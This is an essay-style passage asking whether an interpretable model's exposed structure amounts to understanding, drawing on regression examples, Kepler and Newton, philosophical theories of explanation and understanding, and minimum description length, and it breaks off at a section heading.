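# Does a model that exposes its generating structure understand that structure?

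## What does it mean for a model to expose its generating structure?

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a rule that takes measurements as input and returns a prediction. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and fitting (or training) sets them so that the predictions agree with data already collected. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses a similar definition and points out that it covers both Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network with billions of parameters. The two differ in size and form. Newton's law fits on one line, and a person can see what it does with its inputs, which nobody can do with the network.

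Researchers call a model interpretable by design when its makers have restricted its form in advance so that a person can follow every step from input to output. The form may be a short equation, a list of if-then rules or a sum of plotted curves. Such a model exposes the structure that generates its outputs. Whether anyone therefore understands that structure depends on which structure we mean and on whether we are asking about the reader or the model.

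### Reading a formula

One textbook example is small enough to print whole. Gelman and Hill, in *Linear regression*, took survey data on 434 American children aged three and four, and predicted each child's score on a cognitive test from two facts about the mother: whether she had finished high school, and her own score on an IQ test. The fitted formula is

score = 25.7 + 5.95 × (finished high school) + 0.564 × (mother's IQ)

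where the high-school term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Fitting here means least squares. For any choice of the three numbers one can take the gap between each child's predicted and actual score, square it, and add up the squares; the procedure returns the choice that makes this total smallest.

How easy a model is to read is separate from its fit, which is how well its outputs agree with the data. A reader can work out the formula's predictions by arithmetic. The data file shown in *Linear regression and K-fold cross-validation*, a companion page to a later textbook, begins with a child whose mother finished high school and has an IQ of about 121. The formula gives 25.7 + 5.95 + 68.3, or about 100, but the child scored 65. The reader knows exactly how the prediction was produced, yet it is 35 points too high. Across all the children, the typical error is about 18 points, and the formula accounts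 for roughly a fifth of the variance in the scores.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher, Laura, who predicts Portuguese pupils' grades in mathematics. She starts with a linear model that predicts a grade of 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which a pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. Then she trains an opaque model, a three-layer neural network, and the mean squared error on pupils held back for testing falls from 16.0 to 8.9. (The network also received every other attribute in the data, so these figures don't isolate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model.) The 0.77 can be interpreted by itself, but a single weight in the network can't, because increasing it may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

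To find out what such a network is doing, a person needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour that a separate method produces after training. One common method shuffles one input at a time among the pupils and ranks the inputs by how much worse the predictions become. The ranking can be useful, but it is a second model that describes the network, and it can leave things out or get them wrong. The linear formula needs no second account, because the printed line is the computation. This advantage comes in degrees, since no one can follow a list of four thousand rules even when every rule is visible. Gambhir and colleagues concede that their own ranking of models by interpretability is subjective, because it depends on what a given user can understand.

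### The computation and the process behind the data

The phrase "generating structure" can refer to the model's computation (the steps that turn its inputs into its outputs) or to the data-generating process (whatever in the world produced the data). The test-score formula multiplies the mother's IQ by 0.564, does one other multiplication, and does two additions. None of this arithmetic is part of the data-generating process, which includes heredity, upbringing, money, the design of the test and the way the survey found its families.

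Gelman and Hill warn against moving too easily between two readings of a coefficient such as the 0.564 for maternal IQ. On the predictive reading, if two groups of mothers have the same schooling but IQs ten points apart, we should expect their children's average scores to differ by about six points. The counterfactual reading is that raising a particular mother's IQ by ten points would raise her own child's score by about six. Only this second reading is about an intervention, a change made to one variable from outside while its usual causes stay as they were. In *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, Gelman and Hill treat the effect of an intervention as a separate question, and answering it requires strong assumptions that the fitted formula does not supply.

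Suppose mothers with higher IQ scores talk to their children in ways that raise the children's scores, by 0.564 points for each point of the mother's IQ. Or suppose the mother's IQ has no effect on the child's score, and some unrecorded cause, such as household money or shared genes, raises both in proportions that give the same slope. Either arrangement could have produced the same table of 434 rows, and least squares would return the same formula from it. But if a coaching programme added ten points to every mother's IQ score, the children would gain about 5.6 points in the first case and nothing in the second. We can't determine from the formula alone which would happen.

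The coefficients also depend on the modeller's choices. When Gelman and Hill leave out the mother's IQ, the coefficient for finishing high school is 12; when they include it, the coefficient is 6. Neither figure is wrong, since 12 compares all the graduates' children with all the others, and 6 compares only children whose mothers have equal IQs. When they add a term for the product of the two inputs, the slope for IQ is 1.1 among mothers who did not finish high school and 0.6 among those who did. The earlier formula had a single slope for IQ because the modellers chose a form that allowed only one, so it is not evidence that maternal IQ matters equally in both groups.

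McCormick (2026) states the general problem in *Position*. Scientists seldom record the causes they care about. They record proxies, which are quantities associated with those causes, and typically more than one mechanism would have produced a given pattern among the proxies. A question about the mechanism is *identified* when all of these mechanisms give the same answer to it. When they disagree, more data of the same kind may not help. McCormick's example is the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air. Foul surroundings did predict illness, and cleaning them up often improved health, so everyday evidence fit both this theory and the germ theory about equally well until new evidence distinguished the effects of smells from those of microbes. McCormick is mainly worried about data with very many variables, where disagreements between mechanisms are easiest to miss, but the trouble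 above arose with only two.

A readable model can still have parts that correspond to parts of the world. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model "elementwise representational" when every variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon. Their example is Newton's account of two bodies attracting each other. The correspondence usually comes from the people who build the model, who use background knowledge and a theory to choose each term; an equation does not gain it by being short.

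### Who is supposed to understand

When a model exposes its generating structure, either the model or its reader might understand that structure. It would be odd to say that the test-score formula understands its own structure, because it is a line of arithmetic. It is less odd to say this of a language model that can fluently describe its own workings. The useful test in that case is whether the model grasps the information, meaning that it can use the information to draw new conclusions and not only repeat it.

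A reader can have understanding of a model, which is knowledge of how it computes its outputs, without having understanding with the model, which is knowledge of a real phenomenon gained by using it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates the difference with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the closest empty square, until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated. These rules are quick to learn, and a reader who knows them understands the model. To understand with the model why real cities are segregated, the reader also needs evidence that preferences like those in the model drive actual households to move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

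The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws a similar contrast, following John Greco, between the object of understanding and its vehicle. A visitor ordinarily uses a map of Midtown Manhattan as a vehicle for grasping how the streets lie, but someone can also make the map itself the object and study its colours and typefaces. The entry's other example, a fuel gauge, suggests that someone can also use a vehicle without understanding it, since a driver who learns from the needle that the tank is half empty may have no idea how the gauge works. Philosophers still dispute how much one must understand a model before one can understand anything important with it.

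Scientists draw the same distinction in other terms. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretation conflates auditing a model with drawing inferences about the phenomenon. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether one can tie that structure to existing knowledge of the subject. Their example of interpretability without explainability comes from cosmology. Cosmologists use simple empirical curves to describe how density falls off inside a halo of dark matter. They know what every parameter does to the curve, but they cannot explain why the haloes have that shape.

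### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

The history of planetary astronomy contains a record, a compact regularity and an explanation, all concerning the same planets.

In the late sixteenth century, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the positions of the planets with the naked eye, to within a minute or two of arc at his best. His tables record where Mars stood on the nights he looked and have no entries for other nights. As a model, a table like this is the extreme case that Gambhir and colleagues call "not even wrong". It matches the data perfectly and predicts nothing beyond them.

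Johannes Kepler, who had worked with Brahe in Prague, condensed the observations into three laws, published in 1609 and 1619:

1. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus.
2. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
3. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the sun, so that T²/a³ is the same for every planet.

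If periods are measured in Earth years and distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, the ratio in Kepler's third law is 1. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the Earth and takes 1.881 years to go round it, so the cube of the distance and the square of the period are both about 3.54. Kepler's three laws can replace a very long table of observations, and they also cover nights on which nobody observed anything. Whether such a saving in description length is already a kind of understanding is a separate question. The laws are easy to read, but they do not state what the motion depends on. Kepler guessed at a force from the sun, but no force appears in the laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, he also doubted whether the orbits of Jupiter, Saturn and Mars were stable. The laws could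 not resolve that doubt, and if a planet drifts from its ellipse, they do not explain why.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687. Its law of gravitation, in modern notation, is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the attraction between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton did not confine it to the planets. In the passage that Hanover College reproduces, he concludes that all bodies whatsoever attract one another.

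Kepler's third law follows in a few lines, at least for a circular orbit. A planet of mass m that circles at distance r with period T needs an inward force of 4π²mr/T². Set this equal to the sun's pull, GMm/r², where M is the sun's mass. The planet's mass cancels, and what remains is

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

For Kepler, the constant in the third law just happened to be the same for all the planets. In Newton's equation it depends on the mass of the sun, so we can use the equation to work out things that Kepler's three laws don't cover. If the sun were four times as heavy, a planet at the same distance would have a year half as long. Jupiter's moons should obey a law of the same form with a different constant, fixed by the mass of Jupiter, and they do. The planets must also pull on one another, so the ellipses can be only approximately right. Smeenk and Schliesser, in *Newton's Principia*, credit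 Newton with the first precise treatment of these mutual disturbances, which are the sort of thing Kepler had been uneasy about. Newton's law gives an explanation in the sense that matters here, which is an answer to a why-question that states what the outcome depends on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* recounts that Newton's theory stayed in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, especially because it offered no mechanism by which one body could pull on another through empty space. Descartes had offered a mechanism, a vortex that carries the planets round, but Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes* observe that he had no equation for it. So an account can explain a good deal while leaving a further why-question open, and a mechanism alone may explain very little with any precision. Einstein's theory later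 replaced Newton's, so an explanation need not be final either.

Readability isn't why Newton's law of gravitation is accepted, either. Gambhir and colleagues remark that the law is equally interpretable whether G is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, the measured value, or 1.0 in the same units. With a value of 1.0, the law would make the sun's pull about fifteen billion times too strong.

The question about readable models therefore divides into two claims. The first is that a person who can follow the model's computation thereby understands why the target (the part of the world the model is meant to describe) behaves as it does. This claim fails if people can follow every step and still cannot tell what would happen to the target under an intervention. The second is that a model whose computation people can follow itself understands the structure it exposes. For that to be true, the model would have to use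 the structure to reach new conclusions, which Kepler's laws and Newton's equation do not do when written on paper.

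## What does understanding require beyond prediction?

Most philosophers now think the leading mid-twentieth-century account of scientific explanation was wrong. It treated predicting an event and understanding why it happened as nearly the same thing. If it were right, a readable formula that predicts well would give us most of what we want from an explanation. The cases that changed philosophers' minds apply directly to formulas fitted to data.

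### Explanation as prediction after the fact

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does.

On their analysis, this explanation is a deductive argument. Its premises state general laws, such as how glass and mercury expand, and particular conditions, such as the hot water and the half-filled tube. Its conclusion is that the mercury drops and then rises. The argument explains the event if the conclusion follows from the premises, the derivation needs at least one of the laws, and the premises are true and testable by observation. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, after the Greek word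 for law.

Hempel and Oppenheim then claim that a scientific prediction has the same form as an explanation. We explain the mercury's drop if we look for the premises after we know it happened, and we predict it if we derive it from the premises beforehand. They therefore consider an everyday explanation like "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later connected the model to understanding, claiming that we understand why an event occurred when we see that it was to be expected given the laws and the circumstances.

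Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), splits this symmetry thesis into two claims: every explanation could have served as a prediction, and every prediction could serve as an explanation. Under the second claim, a model's predictive success would amount to understanding.

The best-known case against it is a flagpole, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger. Suppose the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

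shadow = height / tan(angle of the sun)

and the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. This derivation explains the length of the shadow. But we can rearrange the equation to read height = shadow × tan(angle of the sun), put in 17.3 metres, and derive that the pole is 10 metres tall. The second derivation satisfies all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, yet nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. The equation works in both directions and the dependence runs in only one. A reader who has nothing except the printed equation can't tell which.

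When a barometer's reading falls sharply, we can predict a storm. Even if this rule had no exceptions, the reading would not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm. Salmon adds that sailors used the moon to predict the tides long before Newton explained the connection. By 1965 Hempel himself considered it an open question whether every prediction is a potential explanation.

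A derivation can also contain something irrelevant. For example, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills are not why he doesn't become pregnant. Salmon argues that irrelevant details do no harm to an argument but ruin an explanation. A fitted formula may contain an irrelevant term that doesn't visibly worsen its predictions.

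The other half of the thesis, that every explanation could have been a prediction, has held up better. Michael Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis is untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. Untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, but we should predict that any given person with untreated syphilis will not develop it. Salmon thinks this objection works only if we extend the thesis to statistical laws. If the laws have no exceptions, the thesis is hard to deny, since it amounts to saying that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises.

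### A false formula that predicts better

The barometer rule is at least true, as far as it goes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows that a formula can misdescribe the data-generating process and still predict better than the correct formula, when both are fitted to the same data. The argument starts from a standard way of splitting up a model's expected squared error on a new case:

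expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter that would remain even if we knew the true formula. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's prediction averaged over the many samples we might have drawn. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, since each sample gives slightly different coefficients. Someone who wants to explain tries to eliminate bias, because bias means the formula has the wrong form, while someone who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error and will accept some bias if the variance falls by more.

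Shmueli gives the algebra for a model with two inputs. Here it is with invented numbers. Suppose that tuition and homework both cause pupils to do better on a test, and that we measure each in standard deviations above the average:

score above average = 5 × tuition + 3 × homework + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between tuition and homework is 0.9. A researcher with data on twenty pupils can fit the true form, which has two coefficients, or leave out homework and fit only one.

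The noise contributes 10², or 100, in either case. Each coefficient she estimates adds an average of 100/20, or 5, to the variance, so the true form has a variance of 10 and the false form 5. The true form has no bias, and the false form has little because a pupil's tuition is a good guide to the homework that the formula omits. The part of homework that tuition doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the false form's squared bias is 3² × 0.19, or 1.71.

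| Formula | Pupils in the sample | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (tuition and homework) | 20 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| False (tuition only) | 20 | 100 | 1.71 | 5 | 106.71 |
| True (tuition and homework) | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| False (tuition only) | 200 | 100 | 1.71 | 0.5 | 102.21 |

These are averages for new pupils with the same mix of tuition and homework as the sample. The false formula predicts better until the researcher has 59 pupils, and after that the true one does. Shmueli notes that, in general, leaving out a real cause helps prediction when the data are noisy, that cause has a small effect, the inputs are highly correlated or the sample is small.

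With twenty pupils, the false formula predicts scores better than the true one but is a worse guide to interventions. Its coefficient for tuition averages 5 + 0.9 × 3, or 7.7, because it includes the effect of the homework that usually goes with tuition. If a school buys every pupil one more standard deviation of tuition and homework stays the same, scores will rise by 5 points, not the 7.7 the formula predicts. If the school sets more homework instead, scores will rise by 3 points for each standard deviation, but the formula has no term for homework.

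More data would solve this problem in the invented example, where the researcher needs only 59 pupils for the true formula to perform better, but not in the barometer case. A million more readings would improve the storm forecast, but the forecasting rule would still rely on the needle instead of the storm's cause.

Shmueli still values prediction. She treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions, and holds that every model has some amount of each. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the earth at the centre of the universe, but it predicted well enough that navigators used it until recently. Theorists can also use a good predictor to gauge how much they are missing. If a causal theory predicts far worse than a model that uses no theory, the data probably contain something the theorists have yet to find.

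### Unification and control

One way to repair Hempel's account is to keep the derivations and add a requirement. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that an explanation should reduce the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Kepler's laws follow from Newton's, but they also follow from a "law" that merely joins Kepler's laws to Boyle's law of gases with the word "and". Salmon recalls that Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a "notorious" footnote that they could not say why this kind of derivation is worthless. Friedman's requirement rules out such derivations because the conjunction leaves us with as many separate facts as before. Newton's laws leave us with fewer, since Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from them too.

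Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's way of counting facts, and counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks, with rules about what may fill them. Our beliefs are more unified when we can derive more of them from fewer and stricter patterns. A derivation is an explanation if it follows a pattern from the set that unifies our beliefs best.

Kitcher argues, without appealing to causes, that a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. We already have a pattern for deriving the sizes of poles, mountains and animals from how they came to exist and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us one more pattern but no new conclusions. If we replaced the first pattern with the second, we would lose conclusions, because many objects cast no usable shadow. Either change would make our beliefs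 less unified, so the shadow does not explain the pole's height. Kitcher thinks that our judgements about causes come from our efforts to unify our beliefs, and that there is no further causal order for explanations to capture.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Eric Barnes's objection to Kitcher's view that explanation is unification. Using Newtonian mechanics, we can derive where the planets will be next year from their present positions, velocities and masses, and we can derive where they are now from the same facts about next year. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they are equally unified. But we ordinarily think that the planets' present state explains their future state and not the other way round. One could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation, but Kitcher can't easily say this because he promised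 to recover our ordinary causal judgements. Barnes's case seems to me to show that unification can't replace causation, though unification may still help make an explanation good.

On James Woodward's causal account, an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and in particular how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors the explanation cites. Sawing 2 metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow from 17.3 metres to 13.9, but washing out part of the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged. Pushing the barometer's needle does not affect the weather, and John Jones would not become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. The requirement classifies all these cases correctly, and it also distinguishes the two tuition formulas, regardless of which forecasts better.

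Woodward's account also allows explanations to use laws that have exceptions. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of an organism's two copies of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given egg or sperm. Some genes are exceptions and are passed on more than half the time. Biologists still use the law in explanations, and they can do so as long as they know roughly where it holds.

An intervention is already a causal notion, so Woodward's account doesn't explain causes in more basic terms, as Hempel and Kitcher wanted to do. Philosophers also disagree about whether all explanations are causal, since some cite mathematical facts, which no one could change. Neither objection matters much for the coefficient on tuition. The harder problem, as with maternal IQ, is that the formula gives an answer whether or not the world would respond that way.

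### What the person has to have

A correct explanation in an unopened book gives its owner no understanding. Kareem Khalifa holds that the owner lacks only knowledge. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) sets out his definitions. Someone has minimal understanding of why something happened if she has an approximately true belief that a certain fact explains it. The fact must make a difference to what happened, and the explanation must meet the reasonable standards of the discipline.

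Her understanding can then improve in two ways. She can grasp more of the explanations that bear on the event and how they are connected. Hubert and Malfatti borrow an example from Christoph Kelp's similar account, in which someone explains a cannonball's fall both by gravity and by the conservation of energy without noticing that the second explanation can be derived from the first. She can also come closer to scientific knowledge, which on Khalifa's view she does by considering and ruling out rival explanations.

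Bradford Skow gives a case in which knowing a cause seems insufficient for understanding. A pupil can know that the litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red. Stephen Grimm thinks this demands too much. People know that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, and if they also had to know the chemistry, hardly anyone would understand anything in daily life. Khalifa's account allows a middle answer, in which the pupil understands a little and a chemist much more.

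Alison Hills thinks the pupil lacks a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control. Suppose someone tells me that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to people in great need. I may believe this on trust and have only a vague idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand it, I have to be able to draw the conclusion from the reason, put the explanation in my own words and reason correctly about similar cases.

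Grimm traces these abilities to the kind of thing we are trying to understand. In a diagram where arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it, one arrow might run from Z to S, and others from S to R and X. A person who has memorised the arrows grasps the diagram only if she can also anticipate that changing S will change R and X but not Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding compares this to a mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen.

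Khalifa replies that these abilities are "especially unspecial", because scientists already exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan makes a similar point about ordinary knowledge, arguing that even to know that a traffic light is red, I must be able to notice if it changes. I suspect this dispute matters little to readers of formulas. Both sides can agree that a person who only recites a formula gains very little understanding from it, and that we learn more by testing her on a new case than by asking whether she understands. The encyclopedia cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be badly wrong.

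On Henk de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they explain it with a theory that agrees with the observations, does not contradict itself and is intelligible to them. In physics, a theory is intelligible to a scientist if she can see what follows from it without a detailed calculation. Someone skilled with Newton's law of gravitation can see at once that Mercury must move faster than the Earth to stay in its orbit, because it is closer to the sun. Someone else may be able to put numbers into the same law without seeing this. So even a short formula is not intelligible in itself, because intelligibility also depends on the user's skill.

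De Regt is right to include intelligibility, but a false formula can be intelligible too. The formula with tuition alone is easier to use than the true one, and a teacher with twenty pupils would find that it fits her data fairly well, but it would lead her to expect the wrong result from extra tuition. Hubert and Malfatti object for a different reason, which is that intelligibility involves more than ease of use.

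Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard disagree about whether understanding depends on how a person came by her explanation. Kvanvig imagines someone whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a flawed history of the Comanche into a truth, and he thinks this reader could understand the subject. Pritchard thinks nobody can come to understand something by that sort of luck, and that a reliable source is needed. If a computer search finds a correct equation by chance, then on Kvanvig's view a reader with no other reason to doubt it may be able to use it to understand the phenomenon straight away. On Pritchard's view she can't, because her route to the equation wasn't reliable.

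### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that a person can understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes and of what must happen, and pointed out that we can get these benefits in other ways.

Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards against the stars. Someone baffled by this may watch an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and see the Earth overtake Mars on its inner orbit. She has then learnt what the backward motion depends on, but she may not be able to put it into words. Another of Lipton's examples is a thought experiment from Galileo. Suppose that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone,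 so it should also fall faster. This contradiction persuades us that heavier stones can't fall faster, though it doesn't explain why stones fall as they do.

Khalifa has answered that each of Lipton's cases has a good explanation that would give more understanding than the orrery or the thought experiment does. He may well be right, but Lipton claimed only that they give some. If Lipton is correct, a formula on a page is one of several ways to gain understanding. A person might learn what a phenomenon depends on from a model she can't read, by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, but only if the model responds to the changes in the same way as the phenomenon.

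### Whether understanding has to be true

All of this assumes that an explanation must be at least roughly true. Catherine Elgin denies that understanding requires this, and the ideal gas law is her best-known example:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another at a distance, and no such gas exists. Physicists and chemists still use the law to understand real gases, and Elgin concludes that understanding can rest on statements that everybody knows to be false. She compares the law to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which may differ slightly from the shade it stands for but still shows the customer what that shade is like. Similarly, the ideal gas displays some features that real gases share, and we understand real gases through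 those features.

Michael Strevens reads the same example differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks idealisations help us because they pick out what makes a difference. Suppose we want to know why the pressure of a gas doubles when we halve its volume at a constant temperature. We can still derive this result if we set the long-range forces between the molecules to zero, because the real forces are too weak to affect it. A scientist who sets them to zero is in effect saying, correctly, that they make no difference here.

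Angela Potochnik, who sides with Elgin, is trying to explain the full behaviour of a particular gas in a particular container. That behaviour includes small departures from the law, which depend on the forces, so an account that omits the forces gets something wrong. Strevens is trying to explain the general pattern. The encyclopedia suggests that the two might largely agree if they were explaining the same thing.

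I think Strevens's reading is more useful for fitted formulas, because it distinguishes good omissions from bad ones. The gas law and the tuition formula can both predict well despite leaving something out. The gas law leaves out forces that hardly affect the pattern we want to explain, while the tuition formula leaves out homework, which raises scores by 3 points for every standard deviation. A reader can't tell from either formula alone which kind of omission it contains, and has to find out from experiments or other knowledge of the target.

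The accounts therefore set rather different tests for someone who has a readable formula in front of her.

| Account | Test of explanation or understanding | What a displayed formula supplies | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Derive the event from true laws and conditions | A derivation, once the user enters the conditions | Evidence that the formula is a true law |
| Friedman and Kitcher | Derive many facts from few assumptions or patterns | One pattern of derivation | Working out what else follows, and whether another pattern does better |
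| Woodward | Answer what would happen under interventions | An output for every change of input | Evidence that the target would respond in the same way |
| Khalifa | Know a correct explanation | A candidate explanation | Checking it against rivals and connecting it to other explanations |
| De Regt | See consequences without detailed calculation | A form that may be short enough for this | Training and familiarity with the theory |
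| Hills and Grimm | Draw new conclusions and trace the effects of a change | Something to reason from | The reasoning, including which variable depends on which |
| Lipton | Gain the benefits of an explanation by any route | One possible route | Learning from the formula, or from something else, what the target depends on |
| Elgin | Gain access to real features of the target, even through falsehoods | A simplified case | Knowing which of its features the target shares |
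| Strevens | Identify what makes a difference to the outcome | The factors that the modeller kept | Evidence that the omitted factors make no difference |

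## Is a compact encoding of regularities already understanding?

Kepler's three laws take up much less space than Brahe's tables. Many computer scientists and some philosophers think that understanding consists in this kind of compression. If they are right, anyone who can replace a long table of data with a short formula understands what the table describes, and needs no separate evidence about what would happen under an intervention.

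### Counting the bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978, makes the idea precise. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* introduces it with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line computer program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string could print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order. No simple rule produces it, but a code that exploits the imbalance can store it in about 7,200 bits.

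A description of some data D can therefore have two parts. L(M) is the number of bits it takes to state a model M, and L(D|M) is the number it takes to state whatever the model leaves unpredicted. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data written out in full. When a model assigns probabilities, an outcome to which it gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. An outcome with an even chance costs 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand surprise costs about 10. Better predictions shorten L(D|M), but a more elaborate model lengthens L(M). Minimising the sum guards against overfitting, in which a model reproduces the accidents of one sample and then predicts new data badly. Programs that search data for equations often reward short formulas for the same reason.

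Suppose an astronomer has 10,000 positions of one planet at 20 bits each, which take 200,000 bits to list. She finds that an ellipse fits them. Stating the ellipse and how the planet moves along it takes 1,000 bits, and correcting the small remaining errors takes 6 bits per position, for a total of 61,000 bits. A rival uses thirty epicycles, which are circles whose centres move on other circles, as in Ptolemy's astronomy. Enough of these circles can trace almost any repeating path. His take 2,500 bits to state and leave the same errors as the ellipse, for a total of 62,500 bits.

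The ellipse saves 139,000 bits and the epicycles save 137,500, or 99 per cent as much, although nothing in the sky corresponds to the thirty circles. MDL still selects the ellipse, and the lead of 1,500 bits is decisive if we read description lengths as probabilities, because each extra bit then halves a hypothesis's relative probability. But if understanding is compression, the amount of compression must also measure the amount of understanding. By that measure, the rival understands the planet almost as well as the astronomer does.

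The 1,500 bits also come entirely from L(M), which Grünwald calls the problematic part. The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and an astronomer brought up on circles might devise a notation that describes them briefly. Rissanen's later version of MDL avoids this problem in many cases. Instead of encoding the hypothesis separately, it penalizes a model for its flexibility, meaning the range of data it could have fitted. Grünwald's example compares Stevens's and Fechner's formulas, which each use two adjustable numbers to relate a light's intensity to how bright it looks. When researchers generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to them, Stevens's fitted better in 67 per cent of the samples, because it can fit more patterns. Thirty circles can fit far more patterns than an ellipse can, so the later version would count against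 them too.

The gap between the ellipse and the epicycles widens once the data cover more than one planet. Suppose that 850 of the ellipse's 1,000 bits state the general rule for finding a body on its orbit at a given date. The other 150 state six numbers peculiar to this planet, such as the size and tilt of its orbit. Of the epicycles' 2,500 bits, 100 state the rule for adding circles together and 2,400 state the size, speed and starting angle of each circle. The astronomers now observe fifty moons and comets on 100 nights each. Every new body costs 150 bits on the ellipse model and 2,400 on the epicycle model, plus 600 bits of errors on either. (This ignores the few bits that give the mass of each planet with moons.)

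| Data | Plain list | Ellipses | Epicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planet, 10,000 positions | 200,000 | 61,000 | 62,500 |
| Fifty moons and comets, 100 positions each | 100,000 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 98,500 | 212,500 |

For the moons and comets, the epicycles take more space than the plain list. The rival would do better to use epicycles only for the planet and list everything else, but he would still save only 68 per cent as much space as the astronomer. The table also understates the space his epicycles need, since a comet's long, thin orbit takes many more circles than a planet's.

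The encoding with ellipses is so much shorter because the bodies share a rule, which the astronomer has to store only once. The rival needs thirty new circles for every body. If he noticed that the sizes of the circles always follow one formula, he could store the formula and close most of the gap. Such a formula exists for bodies that move on ellipses, but by using it he would be describing ellipses in another notation. Newton's law of gravitation shortens the encoding further, because it makes some of the remaining errors predictable.

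Broad data can thus expose a wrong picture that narrow data barely test. But MDL does not imply that the shortest description is true. Rissanen rejected the idea that statisticians should look for a "true state of nature" behind the data. Grünwald defends the preference for short models as a strategy for learning from small samples, and says that a strategy can be clever or stupid but not true or false. Suppose the data follow the curve eˣ with some noise, and x always lies between −1 and 1. A researcher who uses MDL to choose among polynomials will pick longer ones as the data accumulate, and within that range they will come as close to the curve as she likes. Outside it they may be useless. The polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 gives 2.67 at x = 1, where the true value is 2.72, but 39 at x = 5, where the true value is 148.

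### The case for identity

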